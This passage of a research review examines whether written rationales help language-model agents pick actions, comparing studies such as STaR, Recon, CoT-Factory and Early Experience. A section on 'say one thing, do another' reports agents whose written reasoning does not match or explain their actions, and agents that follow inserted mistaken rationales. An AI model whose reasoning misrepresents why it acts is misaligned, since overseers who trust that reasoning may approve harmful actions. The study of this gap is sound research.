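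This is a particular problem in an ablation, because every reduced version is compared with the same complete system. If the complete system happened to have a lucky training run, every part would look useful. Deng and colleagues also seem to have chosen the number of memories and the form of the prompt after comparing results on the test sets, which would also favour the complete system.

Making many comparisons adds to the risk. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs without correction. At least one pair appeared to differ significantly in 19% of the simulations. The Self-MAP ablation compares four reduced versions with the complete one, using four measures on three test sets, for 48 differences in total. It would be easy to pick a large one and devise an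 explanation for it.

Across four measures and three test sets, 11 of the 12 scores were lower without rationales. This suggests a real benefit, but the measures overlap, and one lucky training run could have raised all the scores. Rationales for past actions probably gave this small model a slight, uneven advantage, which could disappear in a larger experiment.

Deng and colleagues also didn't compare rationales with reflection on failure. That would have required a second version of Self-MAP, with the same Flan-T5 and the same amount of text, whose memory contained explanations of wrong predictions, for example from the training conversations. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explaining correct actions works better or worse than learning from mistakes.

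## Rationales for recorded actions: do they predict and change what agents do?

Self-MAP's ablation left open whether rationales for recorded actions help an agent. Larger experiments have since addressed the question, mostly by fine-tuning models on rationales instead of adding them to the prompt. Their results bear on three separate claims:

- Training on rationales helps a model choose better actions.
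- Writing out reasoning before an action helps at run time.
- The written text truly explains the choice.

Each claim can be true without the others. An invented rationale may be good training data, and a model may act better after writing a rationale that has little to do with why it chose the action.

### Reasons for customers' clicks

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next action of real customers on Amazon.com. Their data contain 230,965 actions (clicks, searches and closing the browser window) from 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 customers who had agreed to the collection.

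Nobody had recorded why the customers took these actions, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasons for them. For each step, Claude received the page, the customer's action, and examples from think-aloud sessions, in which shoppers explained their decisions as they made them. If a customer looking at clothes clicked the filter for four stars and up, a typical reason would be that the customer wants something comfortable and is therefore looking for high ratings.

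The researchers then fine-tuned smaller open models on pages, reasons and actions. In the test, the model writes a reason for the next step, then predicts the action. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the customer's action exactly, including the search words or the product. For comparison, they trained and tested the same models without reasons. They repeated the experiment on OPeRA, a smaller collection of shopping sessions.

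| Data | Model | Next action, no reasons | Next action, with reasons | Purchase F1, no reasons | Purchase F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Amazon | Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Amazon | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
| OPeRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.04% | 35.14% | 71.38% | 75.85% |

The last two columns cover the final step of a session, when the customer either buys something or leaves. This F1 score is high only if the model predicts most of the purchases and rarely predicts one that didn't happen.

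All the scores rose with reasons, but the gains in next-action accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on the Amazon data, fine-tuning on bare actions had already raised accuracy from 4.25% to 16.67%, so the reasons added little. The largest gains went to Llama-3.2-3B, whose F1 score for predicting purchases was strangely low without reasons. About 14% of the Amazon sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same share, always predicting a purchase would give an F1 score of about 24%, five times Llama's score without reasons. Adding reasons may therefore have made up for a training run that had gone badly.

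The comparison also doesn't separate three possible sources of the gain. The version with reasons was trained on them, wrote one before each prediction, and had Claude's reasons for the customer's earlier steps in its prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that they can't easily train a model on reasons and then test it without having it write them, because their format puts the reason and the action in separate turns. Such a test would show how much of the gain remains when the model predicts the action directly.

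The researchers intended the rationales to make predictions more accurate, not to reproduce what customers thought. They consider this enough for an application that only has to predict the next click. For simulated customer interviews, where the reasons themselves matter, they recommend training on real think-aloud data. Claude also had to write rationales for typos and semi-random clicks, which the researchers note the same shopper might not repeat.

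### Hiding the action to test the reason

A writer who already knows the action can find a rationale for almost any choice. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but it would explain ordering water even better. "I like orange juice" explains this particular choice and helps to predict what the person will order next time.

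In terms of probability, a post-hoc writer produces a reason $r$ that is likely given the context $c$ and the action $a$, so it draws from $p(r \mid c, a)$. A reader who wants to predict the action needs a reason for which

$$p(a \mid c, r)$$

is high. Thirst does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Recon selects reasons by the second measure. A model writes four candidate reasons for a recorded action, under instructions not to reveal the action. An action model then tries to produce the action from only the context and one of the reasons. A judge model compares each attempt with what the person did, and the harness keeps the reason that led to the closest match.

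The researchers tested this on conversations, where an action is the next thing a person says or writes. They chose two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers at question time, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. The action model predicted each new remark from similar past exchanges and the reasons selected for them. The baseline used one unselected reason per exchange, much as in the shopping study. A judge decided which prediction was closer to the real remark.

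Recon won 54.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties when Qwen3-8B made the predictions, and 53.5% when GPT-5-mini did. The same Gemini model selected the reasons and judged the predictions, so part of this lead could reflect its preferences. When GPT-5.6 Terra judged the Qwen3-8B predictions instead, the win rate fell to 52.1% (confidence interval 50.4% to 53.9%). Two people who compared 100 pairs without knowing which was which gave Recon a higher win rate, 60.7%.

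Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues also trained the model that writes the reasons, using the quality of the reconstructed action as its reward, but only for the prime ministers. The win rate was 70.0% with the small Qwen3-4B and 56.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, but 50.0% with Qwen3-8B and 52.6% with Qwen3-14B. In one exchange, the trained model's reason correctly stated that the prime minister meant to attack the opposition, while the baseline's reason was defensive and led to a defensive prediction. Larger models may write such reasons without the extra training.

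In another experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for predicting the right action after reasoning, whatever the reasoning contained. When they added this model's reasoning to the past exchanges, the predictions won only 38.4% of comparisons with the baseline. Reasoning can thus accompany good choices by the model that wrote it and still be of little use to another reader.

These win rates all compare one kind of reason with another, so they don't measure how much either helps compared with no reason. Reconstruction also favours reasons that nearly state the action. The researchers acknowledge that a reason can predict what someone did without being their real reason, which for the orange juice drinker may have been a voucher.

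In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) train a model, LongNAP, to predict what people will do next on their phones. LongNAP writes its reasoning before the action is known, rather than explaining the action afterward. It then looks up its reasoning about similar past moments, makes a prediction, and is rewarded based on what the user actually did next. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to users' real actions, LongNAP averaged 0.38 across 20 people, compared with 0.21 for the same base model fine-tuned on actions alone. LongNAP also has a memory and a different training method, so the gain can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

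### Restoring reasoning without replaying the task

Recorded trajectories of AI agents often lack reasoning too, because companies tend to withhold the reasoning of their strongest models. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, developed a way to fill the gap without running the task again. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The November 2026 paper describes the following procedure:

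1. At 70,724 points in recorded sessions on a computer's command line, the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads the history, writes its reasoning and chooses an action. This action doesn't have to match the recorded one.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, learns the reverse task. It receives the history and DeepSeek's action and has to produce DeepSeek's reasoning.
3. For each recorded step without reasoning, the trained model reads the history and the recorded action, but not the result of that action, and writes the missing text.
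4. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, checks whether the text could lead to the action. It also picks out every problem and plan in the text and checks them against the history. If the text fails, the writer tries again, up to eight times in all.

In step 1, DeepSeek reasons before it acts, so the smaller model learns from text that led up to a decision. Claude's reasons in the shopping study, by contrast, were justifications from the start. The restored text is still a post-hoc rationale, because the writer has seen the action.

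In a long history, the writer can lose sight of the one action it should explain. The researchers therefore compute its scores for the next token twice, once with the recorded action in the prompt ($\ell_c$) and once without it ($\ell_u$), and exaggerate the difference:

$$\ell = \ell_u + 2(\ell_c - \ell_u).$$

This raised the share of texts that passed the check on the first attempt from 69.5% to 89.4%. An alternative is to have a model reason forwards and keep its reasoning only when it arrives at the recorded action. That worked on the first attempt in 40.7% of cases, and after eight attempts about a quarter of the steps still had no reasoning.

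To measure the quality of the restored text, the researchers took trajectories that included the original reasoning, hid that reasoning, and had their system write a replacement. They then fine-tuned new agents on each version. The table gives the agents' success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that the agents actually carry out.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
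| No further training | 18.35% | 22.10% |
| Trajectories with restored reasoning | 26.96% | 30.71% |
| Trajectories with original reasoning | 28.46% | 34.08% |

On average over eight measures from six benchmarks, training on the restored text gave the smaller agent 68% of the gain from training on the original reasoning, and the larger one 64%. But on GAIA, the collection of research questions, the agents did worse than without any training (43.0% against 44.9% for the smaller one), partly because they sometimes failed to submit a final answer.

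Training on the recorded actions without any reasoning reduced the success rate to 3.33% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This seems to conflict with the shopping study, in which training on actions alone quadrupled one model's accuracy. A likely explanation is that Qwen3.5 normally reasons before it acts, and training on actions alone disrupted this behavior, which the older models in the shopping study didn't have. The drop therefore shows how much these agents depend on reasoning, but it overstates how much rationales would help a model that can manage without them.

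Poor rationales also did harm. Three earlier methods for restoring reasoning left the smaller agent at 10.5% to 13.5%, below its score without training. One of them selects whichever candidate makes the recorded action most probable, which resembles Recon's principle. Zhu, Liu and colleagues show cases in which the text with the higher probability contained wrong arithmetic or misread the state of the task. The results probably differ from Recon's because a prime minister's motives leave a lot of room for interpretation, while a sentence about the contents of a file is right or wrong. On a subset of 50 tasks, the detailed check in step 4 raised success from 31.3% to 37.3%, but asking a model whether the whole text was sound had no benefit.

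These results are good evidence for the first claim, at least for agents that already reason. They don't yet cover recordings of human actions, such as those in Mind2Web, which contain no original reasoning to compare the rationales with. Other researchers have tried to make rationales more informative by rejecting those that don't lead to a correct answer, as STaR does, or by basing them on the results of alternative actions.

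### Acting at once and acting after reasoning

An agent trained on reasoning and actions may learn to use its reasoning to choose better actions, or it may learn only which action usually follows each situation and write reasoning that doesn't affect the choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, tried to distinguish these two possibilities by following agents through training.

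The experiments used the household game ALFWorld, the simulated science experiments of ScienceWorld, and BFCL, a test of function calling. At each training checkpoint, the agent chose its action both with and without writing its reasoning first. To make it act without reasoning, the harness began the agent's answer with the tag that introduces an action.

Actions chosen with and without reasoning improved at about the same rate during training, and they agreed with each other more and more often. If training had mainly improved the use of reasoning, the advantage of reasoned actions should have grown. The gap also stayed roughly constant when the agents played through tasks they hadn't trained on. To exclude the influence of later luck, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions at individual decisions, and the advantage was again stable. In a sample of 100 decisions, people agreed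 with GPT-5.4's verdict 93% of the time.

So reasoning helped throughout, but much of what the agents learned was available to them without it. It is less certain that training didn't make the reasoning more useful. As an invented example, suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 80% without reasoning and from 60% to 90% with it. The gap is 10 points both times, but reasoning removes a fifth of the errors before training and half of them afterward, so by that measure it has become much more useful.

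Liu and colleagues suggest that the length of an agent's prompt encourages this shortcut. The prompt contains the task, the history, the latest observation and, in ALFWorld, a list of permitted actions. When an agent produced its action, nearly 80% of its attention (the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens) went to the prompt. During training, 73% to 85% of the signal from the action reached prompt tokens, and the rest reached the reasoning. On maths and medical questions with short prompts, the two kinds of answer did not grow more alike during training.

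The researchers then changed the training so that, for 30% of the examples, the agent learned only from the reasoning, not the action. With reinforcement learning, this raised Qwen3-4B's success on unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task from 44% to 52%, and Qwen3-8B's from 86% to 89%. Scores on unfamiliar tasks in the other two environments rose by 2 to 6 points. Agents may therefore benefit from training that gives them less opportunity to go straight from situation to action.

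### Swapping in the wrong reasoning

Researchers can test more directly whether the text controls the action by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt for one decision but inserted reasoning from another, randomly chosen decision that had led to a different action. They cut off the inserted reasoning at various points and made the agent act immediately.

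As training went on, the agents increasingly kept to the action they would have chosen without any reasoning, especially when the inserted text was short. The researchers see this as a growing reliance on the prompt, but it can also be a sign of competence. If the task is to examine a mug with a lamp and the inserted text is about cooling a tomato, a good agent should ignore the inserted text.

Two papers from October 2026 found that an agent's reasoning strongly influences its action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 396 pairs in which the prompt and the inserted reasoning led to different actions. The agent gave the action that matched the reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning was inserted, and the action that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. With 90% of the reasoning inserted, the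 agent's first choice followed the reasoning in 68.9% of cases, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning agreed on the action, so the prompt still had some influence.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a more realistic conflict. An agent has to move files, some of which are locked. Each history exists in two versions that differ in whether a file is locked, and the researchers gave the agent the reasoning written for the other version. This reasoning fits the situation except for the file's lock status, so the agent can't dismiss it as irrelevant. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. In a variant in which the lock changed during the task, the researchers also swapped the histories while keeping the reasoning fixed, and Qwen3-8B's choice of whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

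These findings are compatible with the growing resistance that Liu and colleagues observed, because that study measured how the influence of reasoning changed during training, while the October papers measured how strong it was in particular agents. The findings point to a problem for systems that feed rationales back into a prompt, since an agent may follow a plausible but mistaken rationale even when the correct information is elsewhere in its context.

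Other researchers have looked for the decision inside the model, before any reasoning appears. They use a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates something from the model's internal activity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such a probe can detect whether a task requires a tool, even when the model fails to act on this. Using the probe's estimate to choose how the model's response begins gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than having the model reason first. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies probes to models that reason at length. The researchers strengthen or suppress the internal signal for a tool call to see how the later reasoning changes.

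If a signal for the agent's decision can be read before the first word of its reasoning, the reasoning could justify a choice already made. The signal could also reflect an early leaning that the agent may still revise as it reasons, as a person might. The experiments with swapped text show that agents can change course.

### Phone agents on recordings and in real apps

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025) found mixed support for the second claim, that reasoning helps at run time. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can both read screenshots, on phone tasks with and without reasoning.

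On AndroidControl, which, like Mind2Web, scores actions against recordings, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of less than one point for Gemini and about two for Claude. On ScreenSpot, where a model has to give the position of a button or other element in a screenshot, reasoning mostly lowered scores. One of Gemini's fell from 53.0% to 23.3%. Reasoning in words seems to help little with estimating coordinates.

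AndroidWorld is an interactive environment with 116 tasks in working apps. The researchers tried three agent designs, which differ mainly in how they present the screen to the model.

| Agent design | Gemini | Gemini with reasoning | Claude | Claude with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, screenshot with numbered elements | 35.3% | 32.8% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| M3A, structured description of the screen | 25.9% | 23.2% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
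| T3A, structured description of the screen | 39.7% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 58.6% |

Claude's 64.7% was a record at the time. The paper gives the share of tasks that each model gained and lost through reasoning, so outcomes can be compared task by task, which Self-MAP's published averages don't allow. With numbered elements, Claude gained 12 tasks and lost one. If reasoning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. With the other two designs, Claude gained 13 tasks and lost 7 in one case, and gained 11 and lost 6 in the other. Either result could easily be due to chance, although both also favor reasoning. Gemini gained 12 tasks and lost 14 with numbered elements, so reasoning changed many outcomes without improving the total.

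The contrast between recordings and working apps may partly come from the scoring, as on Mind2Web. The researchers examined 67 AndroidControl cases in which Claude had been right without reasoning and wrong with it. In 47.8% of them, the new action was a reasonable alternative that the benchmark didn't accept. In another 14.9%, the model couldn't tell from the single recorded screen what had already happened. But they checked only the cases that got worse, and some of the apparent gains may be equally artificial.

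Claude also wrote 3 to 15 times as many tokens with reasoning, which makes a phone agent slower and more expensive.

Later work has shifted from studying whether agents should reason to studying when they should. *AndroidLens* (2025) reports that phone agents that reason often become confused when a page doesn't match their expectations, and some get stuck in endless loops. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, trained agents to reason only where it matters. Their method, RACE, removes the reasoning from a successful trajectory one turn at a time, starting from the second turn. If the recorded actions at that turn and all later turns remain nearly as probable as before, the agent learns to skip the reasoning there.

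The researchers compared RACE with ordinary training on four benchmarks, using Qwen3.5-9B. Agents trained with RACE had success rates between 1.3 points lower and 1.4 points higher, and wrote 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens. The agent skipped reasoning on 70% of turns in the science experiments, but on only 6% when searching for answers to factual questions.

Agents evidently don't need to reason before every action, but they may still need to reason sometimes. Earlier reasoning stays in the context, and a plan from the first turn can guide many later actions. The ReAct agents in the household game worked similarly in 2022, with occasional thoughts between long runs of commands.

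### When the text and the action disagree

The third claim fails most visibly when an agent writes one thing and does another. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured this in three phone agents on recorded tasks. They used a separate step to work out which action the reasoning implied, then compared both this action and the agent's real action with the recording. Two kinds of mismatch are possible:

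- In an **execution gap**, the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent takes a wrong one. For example, the agent writes that it should open the Hotel Aurora and then taps on the Aurora Garden Hotel.
- In a **reasoning gap**, the agent takes the correct action although its reasoning implies a different one.

Both kinds of gap were common, but execution gaps were more frequent. Larger models had smaller gaps overall, but even the largest had sizeable execution gaps. Dong, Zhou and colleagues warn that users who find the reasoning plausible may approve harmful actions.

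The measured size of the gaps depends on how well the researchers could identify the action the reasoning implied. They used AgentCPM-GUI, one of the three agents tested, to identify it and checked its verdicts against human labels. They also gave it the screen and the history, which it needed to interpret phrases such as "the confirm button below". But this meant it could sometimes infer the correct action from the screen even when the reasoning was vague, which would look like an execution gap.

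An agent can choose an action first and then write a reason to match, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that the reason explains the action. Replacing the rationale with a different one is a better test because it shows whether the text affects the choice. But factors the text doesn't mention may also affect the choice. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that written reasoning can omit the features that determined a model's answer.

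When Claude writes a reason for a customer's recorded click, it is guessing why the customer clicked. The reason can't have influenced the click, because Claude wrote it afterwards. The OPeRA collection contains 604 reasons that people wrote for their actions, which researchers could compare with a model's guesses about the same actions. That comparison wouldn't settle whether the guesses are right, because, as Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues note, people's explanations of their own behaviour often differ from the process that led to it.

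## Early Experience: rationales with and without seeing the alternatives

A model that explains a recorded click, as in the shopping study, is given what the person did but not what another click would have led to. Zhang and colleagues developed a method, which appeared in October 2025 and at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, that has an agent try other actions at each step of an expert's trajectory, observe the results, and then explain why the expert's action was better. They also trained an agent on rationales from a model that had not tried any actions, so their paper directly compares rationales grounded in observed results with ungrounded ones.

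### Trying the other actions

Zhang and colleagues use "early experience" to mean data that an agent collects by acting for itself, without rewards. They call the version with rationales "self-reflection". It works as follows:

1. At a recorded state $s_i$, the agent proposes a few actions that differ from the expert's action $a_i$.
2. The environment carries out each of these actions, as well as the expert's, and returns the results.
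3. A language model, usually the same one that will be trained, reads the state, the actions and their results. It writes a rationale $c_i$ that explains why the expert's action was the best choice.
4. The agent learns to produce the rationale and then the expert's action when it sees only the state.

The training in step 4 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c_i, a_i \mid s_i).$$

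This is the imitation loss with the rationale added to the text that the model has to reproduce. Each term splits into two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(c_i, a_i \mid s_i) = \log p_\theta(c_i \mid s_i) + \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, c_i).$$

The first part trains the agent to reason like the rationale, and the second trains it to choose the expert's action after that reasoning. The results of the other actions appear only in the rationale. Zhang and colleagues mix these examples with the ordinary expert data.

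Early Experience gives the example of a customer with a $20 budget. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the agent proposes a red one for $30. After trying both, the model writes that the red shirt has the right colour but exceeds the budget, while the blue one meets the style requirement and the price limit. An agent that learned from the click alone could just as well learn to prefer blue shirts. The rationale includes the price limit, which also matters for every other product.

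Both actions in this illustration include the prices, so a careful writer could have given the same reason without trying either. A training example from a customer-service task better shows what a trial can add. The agent tried to look up a customer with a tool called "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip", and the system replied that no such action existed. The real tool's name lacks the word "and".

However, the rationale in the same example mentions the customer's ID, which the system returned only after the expert's call. During training, the agent sees only the customer's name and postcode, so it learns to write down an ID that it can't know yet. Grounded rationales can therefore also teach a model to make up facts, although one example doesn't show how often this happens.

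### STaR: keeping the reasons that lead to right answers

The ungrounded rationales in the comparison follow an older method. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model improve by training on rationales that it had written itself. The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
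2. The harness keeps the rationales that led to the correct answer.
3. For the remaining questions, the harness marks the correct answer in the prompt, and the model writes a rationale for it.
4. The harness removes this hint and fine-tunes the original model on both sets of rationales. The new model then starts the next round.

In one example in the prompt, the question is where you put grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and a cart fits best. Once that hint is removed, the rationale reads as though the model had worked out the answer unaided.

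Without step 3, the model would never learn from questions it gets wrong. With the hint, it can write post-hoc rationales for those too.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0% accuracy. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% reached by a GPT-3 model thirty times larger, trained on answers alone. On the maths problems of GSM8K, fine-tuning on answers alone gave 5.8%, and hints raised STaR's accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

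The filter checks only the answer, so a bad rationale passes the filter if its answer is right. With five options, a random guess passes a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried collecting more rationales by making the model's output more random. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on these rationales did worse. In arithmetic, the written steps became meaningless.

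### The comparison on WebShop and ALFWorld

For their STaR-style baseline, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write a rationale and an action at each expert state. They then fine-tuned the model only on the examples where its action matched the expert's. The agent never tried the alternatives. It is not entirely clear from their description whether the model saw the expert's action before writing, but they report that few actions matched, which makes sense only if it did not. The baseline therefore seems to be STaR without the hint or the repeated rounds.

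The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B after different kinds of training.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Imitation of expert actions | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| STaR-style, ungrounded rationales | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preference for expert actions over alternatives | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Self-reflection, grounded rationales | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Predicting the results of actions, then imitation | 58.6% | 85.9% |

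With ungrounded rationales, the agent scored 22.3 points below plain imitation on WebShop and 6.3 points below it on ALFWorld. With grounded rationales, it scored 10.9 points above imitation on WebShop and 4.7 points above it on ALFWorld. The WebShop differences are large, but the ALFWorld evidence is weaker because its standard test sets have 134 and 140 tasks, so a 4.7-point lead is about six tasks.

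Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the content of the ungrounded rationales, which had not been tested in the environment and often mentioned tools or facts that didn't exist. An agent trained on such text learns to make up similar things and then acts on them. Matching the expert's action doesn't prevent this, because an agent can invent a discount and still click on the right shirt.

### Other reasons for the gap

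The two kinds of training differ in the amount of data as well as in grounding. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B solved no WebShop tasks and a quarter of the ALFWorld tasks, so it probably matched the expert less often on WebShop, where the ungrounded rationales were also most harmful. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps. The STaR-style agent had fewer examples, so it trained on each one more times, which can make a model memorise them.

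A weak model matches the expert mostly at obvious steps, such as opening the first search result, so the filter also removes the difficult steps, where a rationale would be most useful. A model writing a grounded rationale is told the expert's action, so it can explain difficult steps too.

Poor tuning is a less likely cause, because Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts for the STaR-style rationales and reported the best result. But a baseline with STaR's hint would have been a closer match for self-reflection, because the model would then have been given the right action in both methods. If the rationales had also explained the same steps, any remaining difference would have come from seeing the alternatives and their results.

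The last rows of the table give results for preference training with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the expert's action more probable relative to a rejected alternative. DPO uses no written reasons, yet it achieved about half of self-reflection's gain over imitation in both environments. Training soon became unstable, and the scores come from the best version before it collapsed, so they may overstate DPO's performance. Still, part of self-reflection's benefit may come from learning which plausible actions to avoid.

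For the bottom row, the agent first learned to predict the result of each action, then imitated the expert. Zhang and colleagues call this implicit world modelling. It needs the same trials as self-reflection but no rationales, and it did just as well. On these two tests, learning from the results of its actions seems to matter more than having a model write rationales about them.

Ungrounded rationales did improve GPT-J's answers in the STaR experiments and the predictions of customers' clicks in the shopping study. But in STaR, about 70% of the training questions passed the filter even without hints, and commonsense questions can be answered without knowing the current state of a website. In the shopping study, a stronger model wrote the reasons, knowing which click had been recorded. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against training a weak agent on its own untested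 guesses, but weaker evidence against training it on careful explanations from a stronger model.

### Eight environments

Zhang and colleagues tested self-reflection with three models in eight environments. Each cell gives the score after imitation and then after self-reflection.

| Environment | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner: trips of several days | 19.4 → 32.2 | 16.7 → 31.7 | 17.2 → 32.2 |
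| WebShop: online shopping | 41.8 → 52.7 | 51.6 → 62.2 | 47.3 → 58.2 |
| ScienceWorld: simulated experiments | 51.6 → 56.2 | 53.9 → 57.8 | 54.7 → 68.0 |
| BFCL: function calling | 21.3 → 29.3 | 26.7 → 32.0 | 16.0 → 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench: customer service | 24.3 → 28.7 | 33.9 → 39.5 | 35.9 → 41.7 |
| ALFWorld: household game | 78.1 → 85.9 | 78.1 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 85.2 |
| WebArena-Lite: copies of websites | 6.1 → 7.3 | 4.2 → 6.1 | 4.9 → 8.5 |
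| SearchQA: questions needing several searches (F1) | 38.0 → 38.6 | 39.9 → 42.0 | 41.0 → 41.8 |

All 24 scores rose, which is unlikely to be chance alone, but some of the gains are tiny. The 3B model's gain on WebArena-Lite, for example, is two tasks out of 165.

The gains were largest in TravelPlanner, where the agent has to keep to a budget and several other constraints at once. There, self-reflection also beat implicit world modelling by 3.9 to 9.5 points. One would expect written reasons to help in this setting, because the result of booking a flight doesn't by itself show which constraint matters. TravelPlanner also had only 45 expert trajectories, so the agents had little else to learn from. Across all 24 comparisons, self-reflection scored higher than world modelling in 13, lower in 9 and the same in 2.

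The rationales didn't have to be very good. In one from ScienceWorld, about a circuit for testing whether aluminium foil conducts electricity, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it was "not sure what the ultimate goal is yet" and considered several irrelevant actions before choosing the expert's. Yet the same model gained 13.3 points in this environment. For WebArena, Zhang and colleagues filtered more strictly, discarding rationales that argued for the wrong action. Only 3,190 examples remained from 7,044 expert steps, even though the model writing them had been told which action to defend.

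The method also reduces the need for expert data. On WebShop, agents with early experience did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than agents trained by imitation did with all of them, and on ALFWorld half were enough. Where rewards are available, self-reflection can also prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. After further training with GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B reached 89.8% on WebShop if it started with self-reflection and 80.5% if it started with imitation.

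### Unfamiliar tasks and the number of alternatives

An agent that learns to check a budget instead of copying a click should cope better with new situations. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3% after imitation and 72.7% after self-reflection, a lead twice as large as on familiar tasks. The lead also grew for Qwen2.5 7B, from 3.9 points on familiar tasks to 7.0 on unfamiliar ones, but it shrank for the smallest model, from 7.8 to 3.1.

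The results for function calling are less encouraging than their average. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents only on requests they could fulfil with the available tools and information. The test included three new kinds of request: some buried in irrelevant data, some for which a tool was missing, and some that left out a necessary detail. Self-reflection raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on these from 6.7% to 8.0%, but only the first kind improved, from 8.0% to 17.3%. The score fell from 1.3% to 0.0% with a missing tool, and from 10.7% to 6.7% with a missing detail. In these two cases, the agent should notice the gap before it acts, and training on rationales that always end by justifying an action may prepare it poorly for that.

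On WebShop and ALFWorld, self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives per step. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why more can hurt. A larger set is more likely to include another action that would have led to success, and the model writing the rationale then has to find fault with a good choice. The model also struggles to compare many actions and results. But the best number seems to depend on the task, since they considered up to 30 alternatives per step in TravelPlanner and saw their largest gains there.

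### A rerun with newer models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had less success with Early Experience's self-reflection, which they used in *Agentic Critical Training* as a baseline for their own method, ACT. In ACT, the model sees the expert's action and one alternative in random order. It reasons freely and gets a reward if it picks the expert's action. It never sees what either action leads to and has no written rationale to copy. Ordinary imitation training follows.

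The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop and average scores out of 100 on ScienceWorld. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B, WebShop | Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | Olmo-3-7B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 | 62.6 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8 | 31.4 | 22.0 | not tested |
| Grounded rationales | 86.4 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
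| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 | 74.5 |

With Qwen3-8B, grounded rationales raised the scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, and on WebShop longer imitation training did slightly better. With Olmo-3-7B, they lowered the ALFWorld score by 20 points, far more than the variation between runs. Olmo is weak at this game without training, so its rationales may have been poor. But Llama 3.2 3B started out just as weak in the original experiments and still gained from self-reflection.

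Several differences could have weakened the method in the rerun. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth as many expert steps on WebShop and half as many on ALFWorld. They also report that the methods shared alternative actions, which suggests they used one alternative per step instead of the recommended two to four. Researchers also have less reason to carefully tune a rival method they test as a baseline, which applies equally to Zhang and colleagues' version of STaR.

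Liu and colleagues argue that a model gains more from judging actions itself than from copying a fixed explanation. ACT's results support this and weaken the argument that an agent must see the outcomes of its alternatives. An agent that can judge actions is also evidently less likely to follow a bad explanation. In one test, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before the model chose between two actions. The original Qwen3-8B followed it 82% of the time, while the model trained with ACT followed it 28% of the time.

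Copying rationales did have one clear benefit in the rerun. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate household actions without rationales lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 51.5% to 44.6%, while training it with grounded rationales left its accuracy at 51.9%. Rationales, whatever their content, may therefore help partly by keeping a model in the habit of reasoning.

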